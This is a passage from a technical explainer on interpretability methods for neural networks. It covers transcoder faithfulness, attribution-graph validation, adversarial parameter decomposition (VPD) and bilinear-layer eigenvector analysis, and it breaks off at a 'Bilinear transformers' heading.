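Olah proposes comparing the transcoder's Jacobian with the real layer's, as well as their outputs. A Jacobian is a table of how fast each output changes with each input. For the first three entries of p, the real layer's Jacobian has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, while the memorising latent's has 1s everywhere. Penalising this difference removed the memorising latent in the toy model. Olah doesn't expect a perfect match to be the right goal for real models, because superposition adds small effects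 to the Jacobian that the transcoder shouldn't copy.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* used Jacobians to test six transcoders for Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. In late layers, the transcoders' cosine similarity with the real Jacobian was 0.1 to 0.2 lower than that of the model's own neurons. Nearly all of the transcoders' similarity came from latents that were close copies of neurons, so their other latents contributed little on this measure.

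Cross-layer transcoders can also skip steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model that works in two steps. The first layer checks whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and the second checks whether both are true. A cross-layer transcoder can instead use first-layer latents that detect whole combinations of a, b, c and d and write the final answer directly. It then produces the correct outputs but leaves out the model's second step.

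The sparsity penalty encourages one latent to write to several layers, even if the model really takes two steps. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues use, the penalty on a latent depends on the length of all its decoder directions joined into one long list. A latent that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers has a combined length of √2, or about 1.41. Two separate latents that each write a vector of length 1 to one layer have a total length of 2. Writing to another layer therefore adds less to the penalty than activating another latent.

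Ameisen and colleagues recognise this risk in their Copenhagen example. Copenhagen latents activate a Denmark latent, and they then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this reinforcement. If the original model works that way, the cross-layer graph is shorter and easier to read but wrong about the mechanism.

### Checking a graph against the original model

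Because of these risks, a graph is a hypothesis that researchers have to test by intervening in the original model. But some of its predictions are almost certain to hold. If the graph has a chain from latent A to B to C, and attention is frozen, the link from A to B follows directly from the weights, so suppressing A will almost certainly lower B's reading. Checking whether C also changes is more informative, because that depends on what the original model does after B.

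Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence of one latent on another in the graph and the effect of ablating the first latent. This is good evidence that the graphs contain useful information. The tests of individual explanations are weaker because researchers often changed several latents at once, set them to strongly negative values instead of zero, and chose the range of layers with the largest effect.

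When they made the same changes in the original model and in the corrected replacement, the results one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The normalised squared error was already about 0.4, and the differences grew considerably over later layers. In the example with 17 layers, the match is also good at first but gets worse at each step, so short paths in a graph are more reliable than long ones.

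### Training latents to fit together

Another option is to include later layers when training the dictionaries. In 2024, Dan Braun and colleagues introduced end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to match the model's output as well as to be sparse. This favours latents that matter for the output. But the output can then no longer serve as an independent check, which Bricken and colleagues wanted to keep when they excluded it from the loss. Matching the output also doesn't guarantee that the intermediate steps are right.

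Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, train the links between layers directly. They start at the last layer, where the latents have to preserve the model's output, and work backwards, training each layer's latents to predict the values of the next layer's latents. This takes about 1.5 times as long as training ordinary SAEs and less than half as long as training end-to-end SAEs.

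On eight language models, Kaneko and colleagues' method produced latents that corresponded more closely between neighbouring layers than those from comparable methods. They point out that their training partly optimises this measure, so they rely mainly on interventions and ablation as evidence. Training for close correspondence could also spread a mistake between layers. If the later layer's dictionary has absorbed border collies into a separate latent, the earlier layer will learn to predict that latent, and both layers will contain the same wrong division.

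### From one prompt to a whole task

An attribution graph covers one prompt, but people usually want to know how a model does a task across many prompts. The factor dᵢ · eⱼ is the same for every input, so it could give a more general account, but interference makes it hard to interpret. Latents that are never active together can still have large weights between them. For a latent that promotes names of games, many of the strongest links were to latents with no clear connection to games.

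Ameisen and colleagues got more sensible links by giving more weight to pairs of latents that are active together. But if one latent reliably switches another off, the link between them will look unimportant because the two are rarely active together. Restricting the analysis to latents active on addition problems worked better, and most of the remaining links made sense.

Combining many graphs is also difficult because similar roles can be split among different latents. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. They often work around such splitting by grouping latents with similar roles by hand, which takes a lot of work and involves judgement.

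Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this problem in five language models on six tasks, including addition and science questions. For each example, they kept the 10% of parts with the largest estimated effects, and they defined a task's circuit as the parts kept for at least half of its examples. They then measured what share of the parts kept for each example belonged to the task's circuit, and whether removing that task's circuit damaged performance on the task more than removing another task's circuit did.

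| Parts of the circuit | Typical share belonging to the task's circuit | Extra damage to its own task |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

Circuits made of large parts, such as MLPs and attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer), were consistent across examples but not specific to a task, since most tasks used the same MLPs. Circuits made of neurons were specific but varied from one example to the next. In a preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of SAE latents were about as specific as those made of neurons and only slightly more consistent, so they didn't combine the advantages of both.

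The circuit found also depended on the method of estimating effects. When the circuits were made of large parts, two methods applied to the same task produced circuits that shared only 23% of the parts found in either. With one of these methods, the circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. Anyone who claims that a model has "the circuit" for a task therefore needs to specify both the parts and the method.

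Low consistency doesn't show that a circuit is wrong. The latent for 6 plus 9 should appear when the model adds 36 and 59, but not when it adds 21 and 32, so two correct graphs for addition can contain different latents. The graphs may still share a pattern, such as one path for the last digit and another for the size of the sum. Counting shared latents would miss that pattern, and so far researchers have mostly had to find such patterns by hand.

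## What is gained by decomposing the weights instead of the activations?

SAEs and transcoders describe a model using a second network, which can produce the right outputs by a method the model doesn't use. Parameter decomposition instead splits the model's own weights into pieces. It is still a post-hoc method, because the model stays frozen. But if we switch off some of the pieces, the rest form a network with the same layers and nonlinear functions as the original but different weights.

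Researchers want three things from the pieces:

- They add up to the original weights.
- Any one input needs only a few of them.
- Each piece is simple.

In current methods, "simple" mostly means that a piece is a rank-one matrix. Such a matrix takes the dot product of its input with a single read direction v and outputs a single write direction u scaled by the result.

### Why the sum doesn't settle it

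Suppose a layer copies two numbers unchanged. Its weights are the 2×2 identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). We can split it along the axes:

[1 0; 0 1] = [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1]

or along the diagonals:

[1 0; 0 1] = [½ ½; ½ ½] + [½ −½; −½ ½]

Both sums are exact. For the input (1, 0), the two axis pieces return (1, 0) and (0, 0), so we could delete the second. The diagonal pieces return (½, ½) and (½, −½), and we need both. Every angle gives another exact split, so we can't use the sum to determine which one describes the mechanism.

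Preferring the split that needs fewer pieces per object does decide between them, but the result depends on the data. Suppose the first number is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and the second is 1 for square and −1 for circle. Every object then needs both axis pieces but only one diagonal piece, either the one for red squares and blue circles or the one for red circles and blue squares. The diagonal split is therefore chosen, even if later layers use colour and shape separately. Apollo Research raised this kind of example against SAEs, and decomposing weights doesn't automatically avoid the problem.

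Decomposing the weights should help with Apollo Research's other example, where the data follow a curve that the model doesn't use. The pieces only have to account for what the weights do, so they don't need to represent the curve.

### From attributions to adversaries

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), introduced in January 2025, used gradients to estimate which pieces mattered for each input. Every piece was as large as the whole model. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, called APD impractical because it needed a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings.

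Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), published in June 2025, splits a network's weights into rank-one matrices, which take far less memory than full-rank ones. It trains a separate network to predict which of these matrices each input needs, and tests the predictions by removing random amounts of the others. SPD worked on many toy models whose mechanisms were already known, including some with superposition.

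It worked less well on language models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, May 2026) reports that without further changes, a deliberate search could find removals that made the predictions worse than random ones. The paper's method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds such a search to training, along with a penalty on pieces that are needed too often.

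### How VPD trains the pieces

VPD writes each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ,

where Δ is whatever the rank-one pieces leave out. For each token, the importance function (the separate network) gives every piece a value g between 0 and 1. VPD then multiplies the piece by

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, m is always 1 and the piece stays. If g is 0, m can take any value, so removing all or part of the piece shouldn't change the model's output. Δ always has an importance of 0.

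This has to hold for every combination of r values. To see why, suppose the copying layer only receives inputs along the axes or the diagonals. We could use all four pieces from the two splits and mark only the one that matches the input as important. Each input then needs one piece, whereas either split alone needs two for some inputs. The four pieces add up to twice the identity, but Δ can be minus the identity, so the total is still the identity.

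If we keep only the important piece, every output is correct. But for the input (1, 0), if we also keep one diagonal piece, the output becomes (1, 0) + (½, ½) = (1½, ½), which is too large and points in the wrong direction. Testing every combination rules out this decomposition, as well as an extreme version in which each training example has its own memorised piece.

No one can test every combination of pieces in a real model, and random tests can miss the worst ones. Suppose 100 unimportant pieces each change an output by 0.1, half upwards and half downwards. If all of them are kept, the changes cancel out. Keeping a random fraction of each typically changes the output by about 0.3. An adversary that keeps every upward piece and removes every downward one changes it by 5.

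VPD uses both random and adversarial removals. Its loss has five terms:

| Term | What it penalises | Weight in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output when an optimiser chooses r to do the most damage | 0.5 |
| Random reconstruction | Changes in the output when r is random | 0.5 |
| Importance | The sum of gᵖ over all pieces | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | Pieces that are important on many tokens | 0.0001 |
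| Leftover | The average squared entry of Δ | 10,000,000 |

The terms are on very different scales, so their weights don't show which ones matter most. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which makes the importance term more like a count of the pieces in use.

The adversary can be too strong. The 100 small changes in the example could be interference from mechanisms the model isn't using, in which case we wouldn't want to count all of those pieces as important. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they therefore make the adversary use the same r values for a whole batch of texts. These values can still expose faults that affect many texts, but they can't be fitted to the noise in a single one. During training, they save compute by carrying the adversary's r values over from one batch to the next and updating them three times per step.

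### What holds in a real language model

Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which contain about 28 million of those parameters. VPD used 9,972 of the 38,912 available pieces, with an average of 205 needed per token.

Reconstruction was measured in two ways. The first was the prediction loss, which is lower for better predictions. The second was the score that Gao and colleagues used for GPT-4, which is the share of the original training compute needed to train a model that predicts as well as the one using the reconstruction.

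| What is switched on | Prediction loss | Compute-based score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without Δ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important pieces and random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |

The sum is exact by the definition of Δ, just as h = ĥ + e is exact for an SAE. The 82.4% is more informative because it shows that the rank-one pieces account for most of what the weights do.

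If the unimportant pieces were unnecessary, the last three rows would be nearly the same, but the predictions get worse as more of those pieces are removed. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that the SAE for GPT-4 scored only 10% when it replaced a single layer, whereas VPD decomposes nearly the whole model. The comparison is encouraging, but I wouldn't rely on it because the two models differ so much in size and training.

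They also let the adversary search for longer. The table gives the KL divergence from the original model, which measures how different two sets of predictions are and is 0 if they are identical. Setting all the decomposed weights to zero gives about 67.

| Adversary's optimisation steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

The pieces add up to the original weights by construction, but only optimisation tests whether the unused ones can be removed. A longer search finds combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal breaks the model. Some of these failures may be harmless ones that exploit interference. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how robust a good decomposition should be, but they think VPD should be substantially more robust than it is.

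### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs at once. VPD damaged the model's predictions less than ordinary and cross-layer transcoders did at the same sparsity, and this held for all three ways they counted active parts.

This comparison wasn't quite fair, because VPD trains on the model's final output and transcoders normally train to match each layer. When the transcoders also trained on the final output, VPD's lead disappeared. The best of them raised the prediction loss by 0.18, while VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42.

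But those transcoders did well only under their training conditions. Some had trained on the original model's activations, and others on activations that earlier transcoders had altered. Swapping the conditions raised the damage to between 1.6 and 3.5. The transcoders had apparently learned to compensate for each other's errors, which helps the output but makes each one a worse description of its own layer. VPD's results barely changed between conditions, which I find the more convincing argument in its favour.

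VPD's parts did about as well as the latents of normally trained transcoders on a test of interpretability, provided that importances below 0.1 didn't count as active. In the test, a language model read several texts in which a part or latent was active and one in which it wasn't, and had to find the odd one out.

VPD also seems to avoid splitting. When a transcoder was given eight times as many latents, it used more latents, many of them variants of the old ones. VPD used nearly the same number of pieces when given anywhere from half to four times its usual number.

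A geometric test is weaker evidence for the same point. In the smaller ordinary transcoder, 57% of latents had more than one close match in the larger one. For VPD the figure was 2.7%, but a piece with no match also counts as unsplit, and VPD's pieces often don't match well between runs. Across five random seeds, their average best cosine similarity was 0.28 for whole rank-one pieces, 0.48 for write directions alone and 0.52 for read directions alone. Normally trained transcoders scored 0.81 on the single-direction comparison.

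Transcoders trained on the final output agreed no better than VPD, so the training objective may partly explain the disagreement. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, VPD could still be useful, but nobody could claim that it had found the only correct list of mechanisms.

### Why a token gets attention

The attribution graphs in the previous section froze attention, so they couldn't show why the model looked back at a particular word. VPD can split up that decision. Attention compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from an earlier one, and weight matrices produce both. If h is the current activation and h′ the earlier one, the attention score is a sum of terms like

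(v_q · h)(u_q · u_k)(v_k · h′),

with one term for each pair of a query piece and a key piece. (This leaves out Δ and an adjustment for the distance between the tokens.) A term is large only if both pieces respond to their tokens and their write directions match.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* decomposes the weights of a language model's second attention layer. One of the layer's six heads puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token. A single pair of pieces, one from the query weights and one from the key weights, seems to explain most of this behaviour, and the pair acts across several heads. The query piece is important on 96.7% of tokens and the key piece on 99.8%. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query piece had little effect.

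Its other examples involve pieces that respond to particular kinds of text:

- The same query piece pairs with a key piece for punctuation and line breaks, which helps the model find the start of the current phrase or list.
- A query piece for verbs such as "is" and "seems" pairs with key pieces for "it" and "there". The query piece responds to most such verbs, but usually matters only after one of those words, as in "there is a problem".

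That last mechanism is crude because it can link a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. A label such as "detects 'it is'" would hide this, but the separate terms make it easier to notice.

VPD decomposes the matrices for all attention heads together, so its pieces span heads by default. Nonzero weights in several heads are therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism. The removal test provides much better evidence.

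### Do small circuits survive an adversary?

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the pieces behind this prediction both with and without an adversary.

| Circuit for "her" | Only the circuit's pieces kept | Adversary chooses the other pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Found without an adversary: 6 pieces | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| Found with an adversary: 150 pieces | 1.000 | 0.443 |

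Four of the six pieces carry information about gender from "princess", and the other two use "lost" to predict that a pronoun will follow. The same six pieces also make the model predict "her" after "The lady lost". But they give "her" a much higher probability than the full model does, partly because they leave out pathways that favour other words.

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the same problem affects any method that finds circuits by choosing which parts to keep without an adversary. That would include much of the published work, as well as the pruned circuits in weight-sparse models. But they tested only their own pruning on their own pieces, so the claim is a prediction for other methods.

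Some of the failure may also occur because the adversary is too strong. A test on only one prompt can't force it to use the same r values across many texts. Bushnaq and colleagues limit it to pieces that the original decomposition marked as important for that prompt, which only partly fixes this. The 150-piece circuit is also only an approximate account of the model, since the probability it gives ranges from 0.443 to 1.000.

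The best evidence comes from another prompt, "< u , v", which the model completes with ">" at a probability of 0.547. Removing the output pieces of the second attention layer from the circuit left the probability near 1 when all the other pieces were off, but it fell to 0.021 when an adversary chose how to remove the others. Removing the same output pieces from the original model lowered it to 0.015, so they did matter, as only the adversarial test had shown. I think this makes adversarial removal a worthwhile check on any circuit, though it doesn't justify dismissing circuits that haven't been checked this way.

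Passing the test would also let us combine explanations. Suppose one set of pieces is enough for input A whatever happens to the rest, and another set is enough for input B. Keeping both sets must then work for both inputs, because the pieces added to each set can't do any harm. We could build up an account of a whole task this way, which isn't guaranteed to work with circuits that need everything else to be off.

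Even then, we would know which weights matter but not fully how they interact when they feed the same neuron. Bushnaq and colleagues still use gradients to summarise these interactions in their attribution graphs, and nobody can calculate the model's output from the graph alone.

### Grouping pieces by description length

A mechanism often involves several matrices, but each rank-one piece belongs to only one matrix, so some pieces need to be grouped. A single piece can also combine two unrelated mechanisms, and then it needs to be split.

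The frequency penalty encourages splitting. Suppose a piece is important on 32 tokens, 16 for one mechanism and 16 for another. Splitting it in two leaves the importance penalty unchanged, since the total is still 32, but lowers the frequency penalty from about 161 (32 × log₂(33)) to about 131 (2 × 16 × log₂(17)).

Bushnaq and colleagues justify this formula using description length, the amount of information needed to say what the model uses on each input. A piece that matters on more inputs has to be specified more precisely, because errors in it do more damage. They admit they chose the formula largely because it worked.

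They use description length for grouping as well. With k groups, each use of a group costs

log₂ k + αr,

where r is the number of rank-one pieces in the group. The first part is the cost of naming the group, and the second is the cost of describing its contents. Merging pieces that always occur together saves a name, while merging pieces that rarely do means describing parts that the input doesn't need.

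The result depends on α, which the researcher chooses. For two equally common pieces and about 10,000 groups, merging is worthwhile if the pieces occur together more than 13% of the time when α is 1, or more than 60% when α is 10. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune α carefully, and mostly interpreted single pieces instead of groups. Their grouping also compares importance only at the same token, so it can miss a mechanism that does one step at one token and the next step at another.

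SAEs optimize for short descriptions of activations, and VPD optimizes for short descriptions of the weights in use, but we want a short description of the computation. A few simple matrices can still interact in complicated ways, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they don't have a principled measure of how simple a piece's computation is.

### Editing, cost and scale

If the pieces are real mechanisms, we should be able to edit the model by changing them. Bushnaq and colleagues found a piece that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its write direction with one that promotes the letter "o", to make the model turn every emoticon into a surprised face.

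The edit worked, with some side effects. Bushnaq and colleagues compared it with LoRA, a standard way of training a small change to a model's weights. LoRA trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects than the edit on nearby text but more on text in general. With 947 examples, LoRA had fewer of both. The examples came from places where VPD had marked the emoticon piece as important, so LoRA also benefited from the decomposition. They say that they picked an easy case, and the result doesn't show that VPD is a better editing tool. VPD may be useful when labelled examples are hard to get or when someone needs to understand the edit.

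VPD takes a lot of computing for such a small model. Judging by its published dimensions, the importance function has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. VPD trained on about 13 billion tokens, compared with 52 billion for the model. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that training the importance function alone took about twice as much computing as training the model.

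The method also needs careful tuning. If the importance penalty is too strong, the decomposition collapses and reconstructs the model badly. If it is too weak, too many pieces are active at once. The two learning rates, one for the pieces and one for the adversary, usually need a lot of adjustment. The number of pieces matters less, as long as there are more than enough.

The main outside criticism is about scale. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) calls the four-layer model a toy and says that on larger models VPD's pieces are uninterpretable and work poorly for editing. The paper proposes a competing method, so its comparison needs independent confirmation. But Bushnaq and colleagues haven't published a decomposition of a larger model that would answer the criticism, and they expect to need better adversaries and a better importance function to produce one.

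## Can a network be built so that its features follow from its weights by algebra?

VPD needs a long search to find its pieces and another to test them, because ReLU makes the effect of removing a weight depend on the input. Some researchers avoid the search by using networks whose layers only add and multiply. Each layer's weights then define a polynomial, which linear algebra can split into parts exactly. Researchers have to choose this architecture before training, but they still extract the features afterwards.

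### Multiplying instead of switching

A ReLU neuron acts as a switch. When it is off, its weights have no effect on the output. A layer of 100 neurons can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ on-off patterns, and each pattern turns the layer into a different linear map. The weights alone don't determine which map applies, because that also depends on the input.

A bilinear layer has no switches. It computes

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx),

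where W and V are matrices and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Another matrix then combines the results into outputs. Many current language models use a close relative called SwiGLU, which also multiplies two linear maps but first passes one of them through a nonlinear function. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, leave that function out and analyse the weights that result.

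### From weights to eigenvectors

Neuron a multiplies w_a·x by v_a·x, where w_a and v_a are its rows in W and V. Written out, this is the sum of

w_ai v_aj x_i x_j

over all pairs of inputs i and j. The number b_aij = w_ai v_aj is therefore the weight that neuron a gives to that pair. All these numbers together form a third-order tensor, which is a table with three indices, and it describes the layer completely.

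To study one output, we add up the neurons' tables with the weights u_a that this output gives them. The result is a single matrix Q with entries

q_ij = Σ_a u_a b_aij,

and the output equals xᵀQx. Since x_i x_j is the same as x_j x_i, only the sum of q_ij and q_ji matters, so we can replace both with their average. This makes Q symmetric. A symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions that the matrix only stretches or flips, and the eigenvalue is the stretching factor. With eigenvectors e₁, e₂, … of length 1 and eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, the output is

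λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

Each eigenvector is a candidate feature, and its contribution doesn't depend on the others.

Take a single neuron that computes x₁x₂. Its symmetric matrix is [0 ½; ½ 0], with eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 and eigenvalues ½ and −½. So

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²,

and the two features are the sum and the difference of the inputs.

| x₁ and x₂ | Contribution of the sum | Contribution of the difference | Output |
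|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| 1 and −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 and −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For inputs of 0 or 1, the neuron detects whether both inputs are present. If only one is present, it activates both features, and their effects cancel. The last row shows that squaring removes the sign, so a feature responds equally to a pattern and to its negative.

### Digits, clothes and adversarial masks

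Pearce and colleagues trained classifiers with one bilinear layer on small images of clothes and handwritten digits. The outputs have known meanings, so each class has its own u. For digits, the strongest eigenvectors looked like pen strokes or whole digits. For clothes, they picked out edges, such as the gap between trouser legs. Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues were large, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%.

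The top eigenvectors from separate training runs had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. This is a stricter test than comparing two SAEs trained on one model's activations, because the models themselves differed. However, digits are a much easier subject than language.

Another experiment tested whether the method could recover a known rule, which labelled an image "true" if it resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. The trained layer had one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector matched the picture. This rule suits the method unusually well because a squared feature treats a pattern and its negative alike. The rule came from a public interpretability challenge, but Pearce and colleagues used a bilinear network because the method can't analyse the challenge's original one.

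The eigenvectors also revealed a fault in models trained on images without random noise: some eigenvectors relied on stray pixels near the edge. Pearce and colleagues used the eigenvectors to build adversarial masks, which are patterns that make the model mistake an image for a chosen digit. Adding an eigenvector to an image could also activate overlapping eigenvectors for other digits, so the researchers calculated a mask that had a dot product of 1 with the chosen eigenvector and 0 with the others in a selected set.

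They didn't run the model to make the masks, yet the masks lowered its accuracy much more than randomly shuffled versions did. In the model trained without noise, a mask could work using only edge pixels that were active in under 1% of the images. This is good evidence that the directions affect the output as predicted from the weights.

### Where language models still need SAEs

The middle layers of a language model have no labelled outputs like the ten digits, so Pearce and colleagues trained SAEs on the inputs and outputs of the bilinear layers and rewrote the tensor in terms of the latents. Each output latent then has a weight for every pair of input latents.

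In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, one output latent activates only when a latent for negation, such as "not", and a latent that promotes words such as "bad" are both active. It then promotes words of the opposite sentiment. Its matrix has two large eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, much like the ½ and −½ of x₁x₂. A sentiment latent alone activates both eigenvectors, and their contributions cancel. Adding a negation latent strengthens the positive contribution. An estimate from these two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the output latent's actual value. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example.

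They also tested many latents in three models with up to 335 million parameters. For most latents, an estimate from two eigenvectors had a correlation above 0.75 with the latent's activation, but they counted only inputs on which the latent was active. The test therefore doesn't show how often the estimate would wrongly predict activity.

The result also depended on the SAE. With the language model and its tensor unchanged, training one SAE 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The algebra is exact between the two layers' activations, but the latents at either end still have all the problems of SAEs.

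When no list of output directions is available, a singular value decomposition of the tensor can produce one, ranked by how much of the tensor each direction accounts for. On the digits, the top direction separated digits with a strong vertical line, such as 1 and 7, from digits with a strong horizontal line, such as 5. Pearce and colleagues found some lower-ranked directions harder to describe.

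### Composing layers

Stacked bilinear layers still compute a polynomial of the input. If the first layer computes a = x₁x₂ and b = x₃x₄, and the second computes ab, substituting gives x₁x₂x₃x₄. L layers give a polynomial of degree up to 2^L. Adding a constant 1 to each layer's input allows terms of lower degree, since x₁ × 1 = x₁.

In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) call such stacks χ-nets. A single tensor can describe the whole network, but with three layers, 256 dimensions and ten outputs it would have more than 10²⁰ entries. They instead store it as a tensor network, which is a set of small tensors with rules for multiplying them together. The rules form a tree in which the last layer appears once, the layer below it twice and the first layer four times.

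Their algorithm finds the important directions at every layer in three steps:

1. **Orthogonalise.** Working from the bottom up, rewrite each layer so that its output coordinates are perpendicular and equally scaled, and move the correction into the next layer's weights.
2. **Diagonalise.** Working from the top down, calculate a matrix at each connection that measures how strongly the layers above respond to each direction. Its eigenvectors become the new coordinates.
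3. **Truncate.** Delete the directions with the smallest eigenvalues.

Only the last step changes what the network computes. The second step matters because a layer may produce a large signal that later layers don't use. If a layer outputs 10x₁² and x₂², and the next layer uses only x₂², an analysis of the first layer alone would wrongly rank the x₁ direction first.

Dooms and colleagues tested this on photographs of house numbers, using a three-layer model with about 85% accuracy. Deleting about 70% of the dimensions did not reduce accuracy, and deleting about 90% reduced it only slightly. The table shows the effective number of dimensions at each connection, from input to output.

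| Method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each layer analysed alone | 83.4 | 165.9 | 100.5 | 229.2 |
| All layers analysed together | 2.1 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 5.7 |

So the network was much simpler than its layers seemed separately. The first two layers were also almost linear, because most of their weight was on products with the constant 1. This let Dooms and colleagues trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels, where they looked like digits. They expect deeper networks to be harder to interpret if several layers contain real interactions.

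### What the error bound promises

Truncation changes the whole tensor by a limited amount that can be guaranteed in advance. The tree for a three-layer network has 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 connections. If the eigenvalues deleted at each connection add up to at most ε²/15 of that connection's total, the tensor changes by at most a fraction ε of its size. For ε = 10%, each connection may lose up to 1/1500 of its total.

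Dooms and colleagues state the condition with squared eigenvalues, which makes it too weak. Suppose a connection has one eigenvalue of 1 and a hundred of 0.01. Deleting the hundred small ones removes half of the sum of all the eigenvalues, but only about 1% of the sum of their squares. The classical theorem that their proof follows uses the sum of the unsquared eigenvalues.

Even the corrected bound covers the tensor rather than the model's accuracy, and Dooms and colleagues leave a bound on the loss to future work. We can derive a bound for a single input from it, because the output of a three-layer network can change by at most

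ε × (size of the tensor) × (length of the input)⁸.

This is a certificate for every input up to a given length, and it doesn't require the automated solvers that researchers use to check other circuits. But the eighth power makes it very loose, since the last factor is 100 million for an input of length 10.

### When a composed model counts as interpretable

Being able to combine the parts exactly doesn't mean that anyone understands them. Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, use category theory, the mathematics of processes and how they combine, to keep the two apart. In their account, a compositional model consists of:

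- a string diagram, with boxes for processes and wires for the variables that pass between them
- a semantics, which gives each wire a set of possible values and each box an actual function, such as a matrix.

An interpretation gives boxes and wires a meaning in human terms. It may only name a wire, for instance "brightness", or it may also define the wire's values, such as 0 for dark and 1 for bright. A model is compositionally interpretable if its interpretation gives every component a meaning.

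A decision tree with understandable rules qualifies as interpretable, however large it is. We can draw any neural network as a string diagram, but we usually don't know what most of its boxes mean. The χ-net for house numbers has the required structure but has been only partly interpreted so far. Tull and colleagues leave it to the user to decide which terms count as meaningful.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* adds two checks. An explanation based on a part's place in the diagram must agree with one based on what the part does. Each explanation must also be detailed enough to reconstruct the part's function within a chosen error, which rules out labels such as "a mathematical function". According to the paper, explanations of the parts that pass these checks together recover the behaviour of the whole. The recovery is exact only if the error is zero. In a stack of bilinear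 layers without constants, an input that is 1% too large makes the output about 2% too large after one layer and about 8% after three.

### Exact features that nobody would choose

The decomposition of x₁x₂ is exact but may not help. Suppose x₁ and x₂ again encode colour and shape as 1 or −1. "Colour times shape" describes the neuron's comparison well, but each eigenvector mixes colour and shape.

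The eigenvector features also depend on which output we analyze. They are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ for the output x₁x₂, but x₁ and x₂ for the output x₁² − x₂². A layer that computes both outputs therefore has no single list of eigenvector features.

Units matter too. If we measure the first input as z = x₁/2, then

x₁x₂ = 2zx₂ = ½(z + x₂)² − ½(z − x₂)².

In the original units, the features are now x₁/2 + x₂ and x₁/2 − x₂, although the function is the same. The features changed because "perpendicular" depends on the inner product, the rule for measuring lengths and angles. Units between layers are arbitrary, since one layer can double a value and the next can halve the weight it applies to that value. The orthogonalisation step in χ-nets removes that freedom, but someone still has to choose units for the network's input.

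Perpendicular features are also a poor match for superposition. Suppose an output adds the squares of the dot products with the three arrows of the triangle. Its matrix is

w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ + w₃w₃ᵀ = [1½ 0; 0 1½],

so the output is 1½ times the squared length of x. Every direction is an eigenvector, and nothing in the matrix points to the three arrows. No method could recover them from this output alone, because any rotated triangle gives the same function.

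Pearce and colleagues accept that eigenvectors need not have a single meaning, and suggest applying sparse dictionary learning to the tensor itself. That would allow overlapping features but bring back the question of whether the dictionary is unique.

Training might help keep components separate. Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* that in an idealised form of training, the strength of each component of Q changes independently of the others. This would make it possible to remove one ability without damaging another. However, their argument assumes that Q is already aligned with the components of the correct answer, and their experiments use small tasks such as addition modulo 97.

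### Bilinear transformers

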